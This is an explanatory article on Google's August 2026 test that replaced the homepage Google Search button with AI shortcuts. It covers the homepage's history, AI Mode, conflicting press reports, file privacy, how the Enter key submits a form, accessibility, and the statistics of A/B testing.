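# Google's August 2026 test of AI shortcuts in place of the homepage Search button

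## What was on Google's homepage before the test?

Google has run its web search engine since the late 1990s. Its address, google.com, is the most visited website in the world, and for most of its history the homepage showed desktop visitors little besides the company's logo, a search box, and two buttons under the box, "Google Search" and "I'm Feeling Lucky". In August 2026 some visitors saw three shortcuts to AI features in place of the Google Search button, according to Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google Search' button* (2026). By then Google had spent more than a year bringing AI closer to the homepage, mostly through small changes in and around the search box.

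### The search box and its two buttons

The Google Search button submits whatever the visitor has typed and opens the results page, which lists links to other websites, usually with advertisements and often with news, images or a panel of facts. Pressing Enter does the same thing. According to a listener's notes in InformationWeek's *An evening with Google's Marissa Mayer*, from a talk on the page's origins by Mayer, an early product manager at Google, the page went a long time without a submit button, and at first the Return key was the only way to start a search. The founders did not know HTML, the language of web pages, and wanted something quick. In early user tests, people sat looking at the nearly blank screen, and when the tester asked what was wrong, they said they were waiting for the rest of it. Google added a copyright line at the bottom so that people could tell the page had ended.

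The I'm Feeling Lucky button skips the results page and opens the first result. It is about as old as Google Search, according to the technology journalist Ben Schoon in *Google tests replacing iconic ‘I’m Feeling Lucky’ with AI Mode button*. In *Are you feeling lucky?*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin explained the name to the radio reporter Brendan Newnam (2007) by saying that finding the one right page without offering any choices is so ambitious that a person has to feel a little lucky to try it.

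Few people used the button. Mayer, by 2007 the vice president responsible for the search page, told Newnam that less than 1% of searches went through it, and Brin said he rarely used it himself. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, thought most people had no idea what it meant. The button also cost Google money, because people who skipped the results page didn't see the ads there. Tom Chavez, whose company Rapt valued advertising space on websites, estimated the loss at $110 million a year. That outside estimate may well be too high, because he apparently based it on a full 1% of searches, and Mayer had said less.

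Google kept the button anyway, so clicks were evidently not the only thing that decided what stayed on the homepage. Mayer said that a company can become too dry and too interested in money, and that the button reminded visitors that people with personalities worked there. Nielsen suspected that the whimsy also had a business purpose, since it made a very large company look like two students having a beer.

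Google had also used the second button under the search box to promote its other products, more than a decade before it had an AI search product. In 2012 it gave some users alternative labels, such as "I'm Feeling Playful" and "I'm Feeling Trendy", according to Search Engine Land's *I’m Feeling Doodly, Playful, Artistic*. The label spun when the mouse passed over it, and clicking it opened a Google service that matched the mood.

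### Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google added two AI features to Search before either appeared on the homepage. Both run on customised versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which generate responses to text, images and other material.

An AI Overview is a generated summary that Google may place above the links on its results page. Google brought the feature to users in the United States in May 2024. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the Gemini model works with the older ranking systems so that the summary draws on and links to pages that already rank well. It appears only where those systems determine that a summary would add something to the usual results. Google tries to keep it off highly sensitive topics, and it may not appear for breaking news, where a summary can go out of date quickly.

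Since 2024, an ordinary Google search, meaning any query that opens the results page, has sometimes returned an AI Overview without the visitor asking for one.

AI Mode is a separate, conversational kind of search that answers with generated text and links and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Google announced it on 5 March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils Expanded AI Overviews and Experimental AI Mode*. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* describes its method, which the company calls "query fan-out". If someone asks how a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat differ in tracking sleep, AI Mode splits the question into subtopics, runs several searches on them at the same time, adjusts its plan based on the results, and writes one answer. If the user then asks what happens to the heart rate during deep sleep, AI Mode treats the question as part of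 the same conversation.

In the 2025 version, AI Mode showed web results instead of a generated answer when Google's systems had low confidence in the response. AI Mode used more advanced models than AI Overviews, so the same query could produce a different answer and different links in each.

People could see AI Overviews just by searching, but they had to click to enter AI Mode, as Google noted when it listed the precautions around the experiment. This difference mattered for the homepage because the number of people who used AI Mode would depend a good deal on where Google put the button or link to it.

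### How AI Mode reached the homepage

At first, AI Mode did not appear on the homepage, and the two buttons there stayed the same. It began in Labs, Google's opt-in programme for trying unfinished search features, and Google first invited subscribers to its paid Google One AI Premium plan. People with access could reach it by typing a question at google.com and then choosing the "AI Mode" tab below the search bar, by going to google.com/aimode, or by tapping an icon in Google's mobile app.

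Two months later, Google tested an AI Mode button on the homepage itself. On 12 May 2025, the search-industry blog Search Engine Roundtable published *Google Tests AI Mode Button On Google Search Box* (2025), with screenshots of two designs. One put the button inside the search box, where it was grey until the mouse passed over it and coloured after that. The other replaced I'm Feeling Lucky with an AI Mode button, which Schoon noted usually had a colourful border. Android Authority's *One of Google’s most iconic Search features may be getting canned* (2025) described the second design as a possible sign that Google would remove I'm Feeling Lucky.

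Google told the news site The Verge that only people who had opted in to AI features through Labs could see the AI Mode button, according to Thurrott's *Google is Testing New ‘AI Mode’ Button on its Search Homepage*. Ashley Thompson, a Google spokesperson, called it "just one of many experiments".

Websites usually run such experiments as A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compare what they do. Google has long used these tests to settle even tiny design questions. Labnol's *Marissa Mayer Keynote on How Google Works* mentions a test to find the right number of pixels between the logo and the search results.

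On 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States without a Labs sign-up. Google's *AI in Search* promised a new tab in Search and a place in the mobile app's search bar over the following weeks, but did not promise a homepage button. Google kept testing one, and 9to5Google's *Google homepage tests AI Mode button right in the Search bar* (2025) reported that by 11 June the version inside the search box had moved slightly, to the right-hand end, after the microphone for voice search and the icon for Google Lens, which searches from images. Clicking the button with an empty box opened AI Mode's own starting page, while clicking it with a query already typed sent that query to AI Mode.

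This design rolled out widely in July. Search Engine Land's *Google homepage search box rolling out AI Mode button* reported that the button appeared in Chrome and Edge whether or not visitors were signed in to a Google account, while a signed-out visitor using Safari still got the old page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Button Now On Home Page Search Box* (2025) followed on 21 July with confirmation from Rajan Patel, a Google vice president of engineering. Barry Schwartz wrote for both sites, so the two reports are one person's observations, and Patel's confirmation is better evidence. The Keyword's *Google rolls out AI Mode button on its homepage* quotes Patel's reply, "Yup, just rolled it out on google.com." He added that the button was also coming to Chrome's new tab page.

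The general release came a little over two months after the first screenshots. Google had chosen the less disruptive of its two designs, which kept both traditional buttons, so people could ignore the new button and search exactly as before.

Google next added a plus sign at the left of the box, which opened a short menu with "Upload image" and "Upload file", as NDTV's *Google Search Adds '+' Button For Easy File And Image Uploads* described. Schwartz's *Google home page search bar upload feature goes directly to AI Mode* reported that files and images added this way led straight into AI Mode, whereas images uploaded to Google Lens had led to ordinary image results. Neither menu label mentioned AI. However, an experimental blue Send button that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Blue Send Button In Query Box* (2026) reported in January opened ordinary results.

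### The search box of May 2026

At the next I/O, on 19 May 2026, Google announced what it called the biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes the changes. The new box expands beyond the old single line as the visitor types, to make room for a long question. It accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. It also offers AI-written suggestions that do more than autocomplete, the older feature that predicts the rest of a query from its first letters. Google began releasing the new box the same day in every country and language that had AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable had seen variations of it in tests over the previous year.

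Google's reason was that people had begun to search differently. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) described the new box as better suited to the longer, more complicated queries people bring to chatbots. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in an interview for Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* that users were asking full questions in natural language instead of typing fragments or keywords as they once had.

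On the same day, Google also began letting people type a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, so they could get there from an ordinary search without returning to the homepage. This worked on desktop and mobile in all countries. Google also made a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default in AI Mode. By Google's count, AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, but that total doesn't separate people who came in through the homepage from those who used the app, the results page or Chrome.

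The obvious worry was that the links would disappear. Google's post promised that users would "continue to get a range of results from Search, just like you do today". Lance Ulanoff of the technology site TechRadar asked whether people who wanted no AI could opt out. A Google representative replied by email that using the new box did not mean getting only AI responses, as reported in TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026). Ulanoff noted that users still could not decline the box itself, and he expected the classic links to sit below the AI Overviews.

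Google's promise of "a range of results" commits it only to variety on the results page, and an AI Overview counts towards that variety. The promise doesn't specify how far down the page the links will be, and it doesn't cover the buttons on the homepage. The email to TechRadar also described the new suggestions as a way to help people form long questions "where an AI response is likely the most helpful". If that description is right, a visitor who accepts the suggestions will probably see more AI answers than one who types three words and presses Enter, even without clicking on anything that mentions AI.

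Accounts of the new layout differ somewhat. 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) listed shortcuts under the text box for AI Mode, Talk (a spoken conversation with Search) and Create (image generation), and a plus menu with options for the gallery and camera. These two options suggest a phone screen. Ulanoff, who watched a demonstration video, did not even see the existing AI Mode icon.

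The August test's desktop buttons were Create images, Ask about files and Brainstorm. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026) notes that none of them were in the May demonstration. Most of the features behind them were already in Google's mobile app. All three were also already under the plus sign on the desktop homepage, according to Schwartz in *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page*. The test kept the plus sign and also showed the three features in the row where the Google Search button had been.

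## What did users see in August 2026, and what did Google confirm?

The first reports of the new buttons appeared on Monday, 10 August 2026, and a Google executive confirmed the test the same day, US time. Few of the people who wrote about the page had seen it. Most of the articles repeat one report by Search Engine Watch, a news site about the search industry, so a detail that appears in half a dozen articles may come from a single observation.

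### How the reports came out

Search Engine Watch found the new page in the ordinary release of Chrome while signed out of Google. It then found the same page in Microsoft Edge and in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser, according to the technology site tbreak. All three browsers use Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, so these sightings don't show whether the page also appeared in Safari or Firefox. thenote.app's *Google’s classic Search button is gone in a new AI-first homepage* preserves what appear to be the report's opening lines, with only the claim that Google "appears to be testing" a more AI-focused homepage for people who are not signed in. Sina's *曝谷歌测试新版主页* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese technology site IThome, dates the report to 10 August.

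Search Engine Roundtable published its own sighting at 7:05 that morning, with screenshots of the new and old pages. It was still unclear whether Google was testing the buttons or already releasing them, and the article allowed for both. The article also said that Khushal Bherwani had posted the same buttons on X earlier that morning. It doesn't cite Search Engine Watch, so the sightings are probably independent, which makes a browser fault or a faked screenshot unlikely.

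Android Authority tried to reproduce the change but got the old homepage every time. In an article published at 10:17 a.m. Eastern time, its reporter described trying different browsers, setting a VPN (a service that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else) to different countries, and loading the page both signed in and signed out. The Next Web's *Google is testing a homepage without a Search button* names the reporter as Taylor Kerns. These failed attempts are weak evidence against the sightings, because a small test would leave most visitors with the old page.

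Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, then answered on X that the buttons were a test. Schwartz, who had also written the Search Engine Roundtable article, reported the confirmation on Search Engine Land at 8:36 p.m. Eastern time. Android Authority added the confirmation to the top of its article at 5:20 the next morning.

### What was on the page

The search box looked much as it had before. Search Engine Roundtable listed the plus sign on its left, the voice and Google Lens icons, and the AI Mode button. Under the box, the three AI shortcuts (Create images, Ask about files and Brainstorm) replaced the Google Search button. I'm Feeling Lucky was at the bottom right, according to TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button*.

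Android Authority pointed out that nothing on this page explicitly mentioned searching the web. Visitors could still get the usual results by typing a query and pressing Enter, but they had to know or guess that. The article calls the third shortcut both "Brainstorm" and "Brainstorm with me", so the longer phrase may have appeared on the button or on the screen it opened.

tbreak and The Next Web both reported that the three shortcuts disappeared when Search Engine Watch signed in and came back when it signed out. TechSpot reported that the signed-in page had both traditional buttons under the search box and still had AI Mode inside the box.

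The shortcuts disappeared after signing in and returned after signing out, which is better evidence than a single screenshot of each page would be. If they had only disappeared, Google might have happened to end the test or move the visitor to another version at that moment. Their return makes either coincidence less likely. But only Search Engine Watch seems to have tried this, and the articles that mention its check don't report a second one. tbreak inferred that Google was aiming the test at anonymous visitors, which is a reasonable guess, but Google never explained the difference.

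Create images was the only one of the three shortcuts that required a Google account. Someone who clicked it while signed out would be asked to sign in. After signing in, they would presumably return to a homepage without the shortcut and have to find the same tool under the plus sign.

### Did I'm Feeling Lucky survive?

The reports conflict most directly over whether the I'm Feeling Lucky button was also removed. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the new buttons appeared "in place of the Google Search and I'm Feeling Lucky buttons". Android Authority, The Next Web, TechSpot, tbreak and Sina reported that only the Google Search button had gone. *Google tests removing the Search button*, by the technology blogger Brinkmann (2026), and *Google is testing an AI-first homepage* (2026), a Digital Trends article reposted by Ammon News, reported the same.

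All seven drew on Search Engine Watch, so the first-hand observations are closer to one against one than seven against one.

The screenshots suggest that the I'm Feeling Lucky button survived. Android Authority and Sina both printed Search Engine Watch's pictures of the page and described the button as still there, and a writer with the picture in the same article is unlikely to get that wrong. Schwartz, who wrote the conflicting report, later provided better evidence. His 1 October article, *Google Search Testing Dropping I'm Feeling Lucky Button* (2026), covered a later experiment and included a screenshot of I'm Feeling Lucky with the AI buttons next to it. He wrote that "this part is not new" and linked to his August article. He evidently thought the August page had kept the button, so his original sentence was probably loosely worded.

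Both accounts could also be right if Google showed some people a version without I'm Feeling Lucky. The October article also shows that the buttons can change once a visitor starts typing and the list of suggestions opens, so two people could see different buttons on the same version of the homepage. I think neither explanation is needed to account for one sentence in a short early post, but the evidence doesn't rule them out.

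### Was AI Mode a fourth shortcut?

Tom's Guide's *After 25 years, Google's iconic Search button is disappearing for some users* listed AI Mode first among four replacements for the Google Search button, followed by the three shortcuts. The other descriptions put AI Mode inside the search box, where Google had placed it in July 2025. Search Engine Roundtable listed AI Mode separately from the new buttons, and The Next Web wrote that it "stays inside the search box itself".

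AI Mode was almost certainly part of the normal page and not a replacement for anything, because it stayed when Search Engine Watch signed in and the three shortcuts disappeared. tbreak wrote of "four entry points", an easy mistake to make because Search Engine Watch had tested AI Mode along with the shortcuts. The difference matters a little for judging the test, since signed-out visitors already had a way into AI Mode from the homepage, and the test gave them three more prominent routes to particular AI features.

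There may have been more than three buttons. Search Engine Roundtable later added a screenshot from Marie Haynes, a search consultant, under the words "More button options under the search box". The update doesn't include her browser or country, or whether she was signed in. Google could have been comparing several sets of buttons, or changing the set during the day. Create images, Ask about files and Brainstorm are the buttons in the best-documented version of the page, but there was probably at least one other version.

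A few articles claim more about who could see the page than the observations support. The Next Web and Ammon News both report that location, browser and session all seem to matter. The little evidence available suggests that browser doesn't. Search Engine Watch got the same page in three browsers, and Kerns got the old page in every browser tested. Changing the VPN's country made no difference for Kerns either. Signing in and out is the only change that anyone saw make a difference. tbreak mentioned account, session and location only as possible limits, which is about as much as anyone outside Google could support.

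### What Stein confirmed

Search Engine Roundtable quoted Stein as calling the change "a small test on desktop" meant to "help people find new things they can do with Search". He said it did not affect how the core search box worked, and that people could add a question and press Enter as usual, "which is how most people search anyways!"

Google confirmed that it was deliberately testing the buttons, not releasing them. It said it made the change because people did not know about features that Search already had. That reason fits the facts reasonably well, since visitors otherwise had to open the plus-sign menu to find the three tools.

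But Stein did not mention the Google Search button. His assurance about the search box was accurate for people who pressed Enter, though the page had changed for those who clicked the button. Brinkmann thought this would be no great problem for people who knew about the Enter key, but that some of the others might open AI Mode instead. Stein's remark about how most people search suggests that Google knows roughly how many people click the button. He gave no figure, and at Google's scale even a minority could be a very large number of people.

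Some coverage gave his words a wider meaning. Tom's Guide introduced the quotation by saying that Stein "said the company isn't getting rid of traditional search", but the quoted sentences describe only how the box worked during the test. Android Authority paraphrased "a small test" as a test with "a small number of users", a natural reading, though "small" could still mean a great many people.

Stein also did not say that the test was limited to signed-out users. That detail comes from Search Engine Watch's observations. Google had restricted its May 2025 test of an AI Mode button to people who had opted in through Labs, but Stein described no such limit in August 2026. If Search Engine Watch was right, the new test reached people who could hardly have opted in, because Labs works through a Google account and they were signed out.

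He also didn't say which countries were involved, how long the test would run or what result would lead Google to keep the new row of buttons. The stated purpose suggests that Google would count how many people tried the features, but it might equally have looked at whether people searched less or came back.

### Articles that missed the confirmation

Several articles state that Google had confirmed nothing, but this is mostly a matter of timing rather than a dispute about Stein's post. Android Authority's first version called the extent of the test unclear and included no confirmation because the reporter had none. tbreak wrote that Google had not announced the layout, and that it might be a test or a wider release. The Next Web wrote that Google had "confirmed nothing about the size of the test, or whether it ships". The tbreak and Next Web articles don't mention Stein and were probably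 written without knowledge of his post.

Ammon News reposted the Digital Trends article on the afternoon of 11 August, Jordanian time, and kept the line that Google hadn't confirmed the scope of the change. The Next Web dates the original to the same day as Search Engine Watch's report, so the repost made the article look newer than it was. TechSpot reported on 11 August that Google had not offered any word on the new page, although Stein's post had been public since the previous evening.

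Stein's post didn't indicate whether the page would become a general release, so The Next Web's point about that still held. The answer came in November, when Google began a global change to the desktop homepage that would remove the Google Search button, according to Mehta (2026) in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*.

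## What do the AI shortcuts do, and how do you still run an ordinary search?

None of the three AI shortcuts ran an ordinary search, as Brinkmann pointed out. "Create images" led to Google's image generator, "Ask about files" to a file upload, and "Brainstorm" to a conversation with Gemini. The simplest way to reach the usual results page was to type a query and press Enter.

### Create images

Android Authority reported that clicking Create images brought up a few suggested types of picture to make with Nano Banana, a Google image model. Windows Report's *Google Search Adds Image Creation Through AI Mode on Desktop* describes the model as a lighter one built for speed. The user picks a suggestion or types a description, and the model generates a picture from it. Google's help page *Create and edit images in AI Mode* says people can also upload their own picture and describe the changes they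 want.

According to tbreak, users had to sign in to generate a picture, so a signed-out user could probably still browse the suggestions. Windows Report's instructions for making images from the homepage in any browser also start with signing in, so Google probably didn't introduce this requirement for the August test.

Google hasn't explained why only this shortcut needed an account. The Next Web guessed that cost was the reason, since generating a picture takes more computing than reading a file. Google's limits fit that guess. People without a paid Google AI plan can make up to 20 images in 24 hours, while the three paid plans allow 50, 100 and 1,000. Google would have trouble enforcing the 20-image limit if people weren't signed in.

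Age checks are a weaker explanation. Google restricts image creation to adults, and an account helps it check a person's age. But Google also limited PDF uploads to adults when it announced them in 2025, and Ask about files still worked for signed-out users in August.

### Ask about files

"Ask about files" lets people upload a document or picture and ask questions about it. Someone could upload a library's membership rules and ask what the late fee is. Google's *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* says that AI Mode analyses the file, compares it with relevant information from the web, and writes an answer with links. The answer may therefore include information that isn't in the file.

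The plus sign in the search box does much the same thing. tbreak reported that users could attach a file with it before submitting a question, without signing in. Signed-out uploads were already possible eight months earlier, when 9to5Google's *The Google Search homepage adds a ‘plus’ menu* (2025) reported that the upload menu appeared in signed-out Incognito (private browsing) windows in Chrome.

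A query with a file attached opens AI Mode instead of the results page, even when the user clicks search, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Bar Adds Upload Image/File That Goes To AI Mode* (2025) showed. Anyone who wants ordinary results should remove the attachment first.

People can ask AI Mode about images and PDFs, according to Google's help page. They can choose a file from their computer, drag it onto the page or paste it in. The help page doesn't give a maximum file size.

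Other file types may work too. In *Chrome AI Mode tests support for more file types, not just PDFs*, Venkat found that AI Mode in Chrome Canary, an early test version of the browser, accepted Word documents, text files, CSV spreadsheet data and Windows installer files. It also accepted several files at once. The homepage may have been stricter.

Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* lists a limit of ten files per prompt for the Gemini app, which is separate from Search. tbreak compared the Gemini and Search features, so readers could easily assume the same limit applies to Search.

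### What happens to an uploaded file?

When a user is signed in, Google saves images and files to the account's history if Search Services History is on and the "Save media" box is checked, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. The user chooses how long to keep that history and can delete it at any time.

Google may also use saved history to train its generative AI models. It disconnects the data from the account first and keeps the training data for up to four years. Human reviewers may look at some of the history, though Google promises to ask permission before it shares people's media with outside reviewers to improve its models. If someone turns Search Services History off, Google doesn't use their future activity for AI training unless they send Google feedback.

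Some people may have these settings on without remembering choosing them. During 2026, Google was gradually moving Search out of an older setting, Web & App Activity. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* says that anyone who had the old setting on would start with the new history on too.

The August test mostly concerned signed-out users, and both settings apply only to accounts. A file uploaded while signed out isn't linked to the user's name or account, so it doesn't go into any account's history. But Google may use search activity in that browser to customise results and ads, unless the user turns this off separately or searches in a private window. The help page on history gives no storage period for files that signed-out users upload, so it's unclear whether Google deletes them once it has answered the question.

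### Brainstorm

Brainstorm is the least well described of the three. Android Authority thought it probably let people chat with Google's AI on any subject, and The Next Web said it opened a conversation with Gemini.

Neither description explains how Brainstorm differs from clicking the AI Mode button and typing "help me think of ideas". Brainstorm may only have opened AI Mode with an invitation to begin. The label could still matter, because someone who doesn't know what "AI Mode" means can easily guess what Brainstorm is for.

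Signed-out users probably couldn't return to the conversation later. Google's AI Mode help page says that people need to have history turned on to resume a conversation, and this history is part of an account. Signing in would therefore be useful for planning a wedding over several weeks, but not for getting five cat names.

### Where does "library opening hours" take you?

If a visitor to the August homepage types "library opening hours", the page that opens depends on what the visitor does next.

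| What the visitor does | What opens |
|---|---|
| Presses Enter | Google's results page |
| Clicks a suggestion under the box | Usually the results page, for the suggested query |
| Clicks the AI Mode button | AI Mode, with a generated answer |
| Clicks I'm Feeling Lucky | The first result, perhaps a library's own website |
| Types the query in Chrome's address bar instead | Google's results page |

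Pressing Enter runs an ordinary search, but an AI Overview may still appear above the links. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says the summary can be especially helpful when someone wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. An AI Overview may therefore be less likely for a search for one library's opening hours than for a question about how to choose a mortgage. Google decides whether to show one for each search, and the visitor can't tell beforehand.

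Suggestions are less predictable. Most run the suggested query, but Google has tried at least two other kinds. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Showing AI Mode In Autocomplete Search Suggestions* (2025) described shortcuts in the suggestion list that opened AI Mode. Schwartz couldn't reproduce them and assumed they were a test. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Autocomplete With AI Overview Search Icon* (2026) showed a suggestion marked with a magnifying glass and the Gemini logo. It offered a longer query and opened the results page with the AI Overview fully expanded. It isn't clear whether either kind appeared on the August page, but it's worth checking the icon beside a suggestion before clicking.

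The AI Mode button sends the typed words to AI Mode, which might give the library's hours in a sentence and then take a follow-up question such as "what about Sundays?" Google warns that AI responses may include mistakes and recommends checking important information in more than one place. The library's own website is the obvious place to check opening hours, especially around public holidays.

I'm Feeling Lucky is risky for such a vague query because the first result could be for a library in another town. The button works best when the visitor already knows which page should come first. None of the reports on the August test describe clicking it, so the table shows what it is designed to do.

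Searching from the address bar bypasses the homepage, so people who always search this way would not have noticed the August test. In Chrome, these searches open the standard results page by default, according to Tech Edition's *Google tests option to direct Chrome searches to AI Mode*. The article also described an unannounced option that would send them straight to AI Mode. If Google made that option the default, the address bar would no longer be a reliable way to run an ordinary search.

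### How to see only links

Google does not let people turn off AI Overviews, which it describes on its help page as a core feature of Search. It recommends the Web filter instead. People run an ordinary search and then select "Web" on the results page, which leaves only text-based links.

The filter removes more than the AI Overview. It probably also removes knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that Google shows for places, people and organisations, because the same help page compares AI Overviews to them. Someone looking for a library's hours might therefore have to open the library's website.

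The "AI in Search" switch in Labs only controls whether a person gets Google's experimental features early, and does not turn off AI Overviews. It also requires signing in, so it didn't help the people who saw the August page.

### Why Enter works without a button

A search box normally belongs to a form, the HTML that tells the browser what text to collect and where to send it. Most forms have a submit button, but browsers can usually send a form without one. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the HTML standard that browser makers follow, calls this "implicit submission". The usual example is pressing Enter in a text field. The standard strongly encourages browsers to support it because some web pages can't be used any other way.

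If the form has a submit button, pressing Enter makes the browser act as if the user had clicked the first one in the page's code. hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* notes that the page's scripts also receive a click event. If that button is disabled, Enter won't submit the form, according to HTMHell's *Submit to the Quirks of HTML* (2024).

When a visitor presses Enter in a form with no submit button, the browser submits the form only if it has no more than one field for typed text, dates or numbers. A form with a single search box meets this condition. The browser then typically adds the typed words to the address of the results page and opens it. For a simple search form, the results page receives the same query whether the visitor pressed Enter or clicked a button.

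If Google had simply deleted the Google Search button, these rules could have made Enter trigger I'm Feeling Lucky, which was still on the page. If that was an ordinary submit button in the same form, it would have become the first one in the code, and pressing Enter would have skipped the results page and opened a single website. Stein said that Enter worked as usual, so this evidently did not happen.

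Google could have avoided the problem by leaving a hidden search button in the code, because the rule depends on the order of the code and not on what the visitor can see. It could also have used its own script to handle the Enter key. A script is quite likely, because the search box that Google introduced in May 2026 expands over several lines, and in an ordinary multi-line text field Enter starts a new line unless a script changes that. The HTML standard shows how a search page can work without a visible button, but not which method Google used.

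### Who needs something to click?

People who type on a physical keyboard can easily search without the button once they know to press Enter, but others may depend more on a visible button. Someone who uses only a mouse, a head-controlled pointer or an eye tracker can click a button directly, but may have to open an on-screen keyboard to press Enter. A person with limited movement may use a switch, a device with one or two large buttons, to step through the controls on the screen and select one. People who use voice control often say the name of the button they want, and "click Google Search" won't work if that button is missing.

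All of them may have ways around this. On-screen keyboards usually have an Enter key, voice control software can generally press keys on command, and users can click a suggestion in the list. But these are extra steps, and people have to know about them.

HTMHell cites a recommendation in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international guidance on making websites usable for disabled people, that all forms should include a submit button. That is a good argument for keeping a button, but it doesn't show that the August page was inaccessible, because a form can have a button that sighted visitors can't see but a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) can still find. The press reports on the test don't include a trial with a screen reader, a switch or voice control. Judging the page's accessibility would require such a trial, or at least a look at the page's code.

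A blue Send button that Google tested in January 2026 could have solved most of this. It appeared inside the search box when someone began typing, apparently in place of the AI Mode button, and clicking it opened ordinary results rather than AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable had screenshots and a video from one user, Shameem Adhikarath, and later added that Khushal Bherwani had seen the button too. Schwartz still had the usual box in every browser he tried.

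It is unclear whether the August page had a Send button. Search Engine Roundtable didn't list one among the page's controls, but the January button appeared only after the visitor typed something, so a picture of an empty search box doesn't show whether there was one. Stein and Android Authority both told people to press Enter. One of them would probably have mentioned a Send button if there had been one, so it is more likely that there was none, although a short post could have left it out.

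The same doubt applies to the November page. Mehta described three new buttons for Gemini-powered features, introduced as the Google Search button was being phased out, but that doesn't establish what appears inside the box once someone starts to type. Anyone with the new page can check by typing a word and looking at the right-hand end of the box before pressing Enter.

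## How is a test like this run, and what can it show?

Google has not published the design of the August test, including how it chose participants and what it measured. The likely outline is still fairly clear, because Google describes how it usually tests changes to Search and its researchers have written about their methods.

### From random assignment to launch

Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes what the company calls live traffic experiments. Google turns on a new feature for a small percentage of people, usually starting at 0.1%, and compares them with a control group that doesn't have it. It looks at many measures, including what people clicked, how many searches they made, how often they abandoned a search and how long they took to click a result. Experienced engineers and data scientists then review the data and decide whether to launch the change.

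Google has to put each visitor in a group and keep them there. Its experiments typically do this by cookie, according to Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and receives back on each visit. A common method is to run the cookie's identifier through a formula that gives a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. Browsers with the number 1 might get the new page, and those with the number 2 might be the control group. The same cookie always gives the same number, so a signed-out user who comes back the next day sees the same version.

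Both groups use Google on the same days, so a school holiday or a big news story affects them equally. If Google compared August with July, it couldn't separate the effect of the buttons from everything else that had changed. Google also runs A/A tests, in which both groups get the same page. If the groups still differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the assignment or the counting.

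Google ran 16,871 live traffic experiments in 2023, the latest year on its page, and made 4,781 launches. For 2019, it reported more than 17,000 experiments and around 3,600 launches. Google may run several experiments on one change, for example to compare different sets of buttons, so dividing launches by experiments doesn't give the share of tests that succeed. The counts do show that live tests are routine, and that a feature being tested is little indication of whether it will launch.

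Google runs many of these experiments at once. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* described a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. If 800 experiments each needed 0.1% of visitors for the new version and another 0.1% for the control group, and no visitor could be in more than one, Google would need 160% of its visitors.

Google had solved this problem by 2010 by letting experiments overlap. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes a system that sorts the changeable parts of Search into layers. A visitor can be in one experiment per layer, and Google assigns visitors separately in each layer. Someone could therefore get new homepage buttons and a slightly different ranking of results on the same day. The ranking change would appear about equally often among visitors with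 and without the new buttons, so it wouldn't normally distort the comparison between them.

### Why another browser may not show the page

Kerns tried several browsers and VPN countries without finding the new page, which is what random assignment would usually produce. Each browser keeps its own cookies, so switching from Chrome to Edge gives one more chance of being assigned the page. If Google showed it to 0.1% of browsers, someone who tried five would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. They would need roughly 700 fresh cookies for a 50% chance.

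Changing the VPN's country may not give the browser a new random assignment, because the cookie can stay the same. It would help only if Google had limited the test to certain countries, and the browser would still need a number that puts it in the test group. Signing in can also affect who sees the test, because Google can assign people by account instead of by cookie, or leave signed-in people out.

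Search Engine Watch's sightings in three browsers are harder to explain. If Google assigned each browser separately and showed the page to 0.1% of visitors, then after finding it in Chrome, Search Engine Watch had a one in a million chance of also getting it in both Edge and Comet. At 10%, the chance would still have been only one in 100. So Google probably either included a much larger share of signed-out visitors than it usually starts with, or assigned them by something the three browsers had in common, such as their network address. Search Engine Watch might also have opened many new sessions until the page appeared, though the reports don't mention that.

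### How many visits would a test need?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2.0% of visits to the old homepage start an AI task, such as uploading a file, and Google wants to know whether the AI shortcuts raise this to 2.1%. Two groups will always differ a little by chance, so each has to be large enough for Google to tell a real rise from chance.

Researchers usually set two standards before they start. With 5% significance, a test of buttons that make no difference will wrongly find an effect only 5% of the time. With 80% power, a test of buttons that really do cause the rise will detect it 80% of the time. The number of visits needed in each group is then about

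n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from the two standards, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors (a measure of how much a result varies by chance). Adding these, squaring the sum and doubling it, because both groups vary, gives 15.7, which people round up.

Here p is 0.02 and d is 0.001, so each group needs 313,600 visits. The control group would have about 6,270 AI tasks and the test group about 6,590, a difference of only some 300 tasks. Detecting a rise to 2.5% would take only about 12,500 visits per group, because making the difference five times as large cuts the number of visits by a factor of 25.

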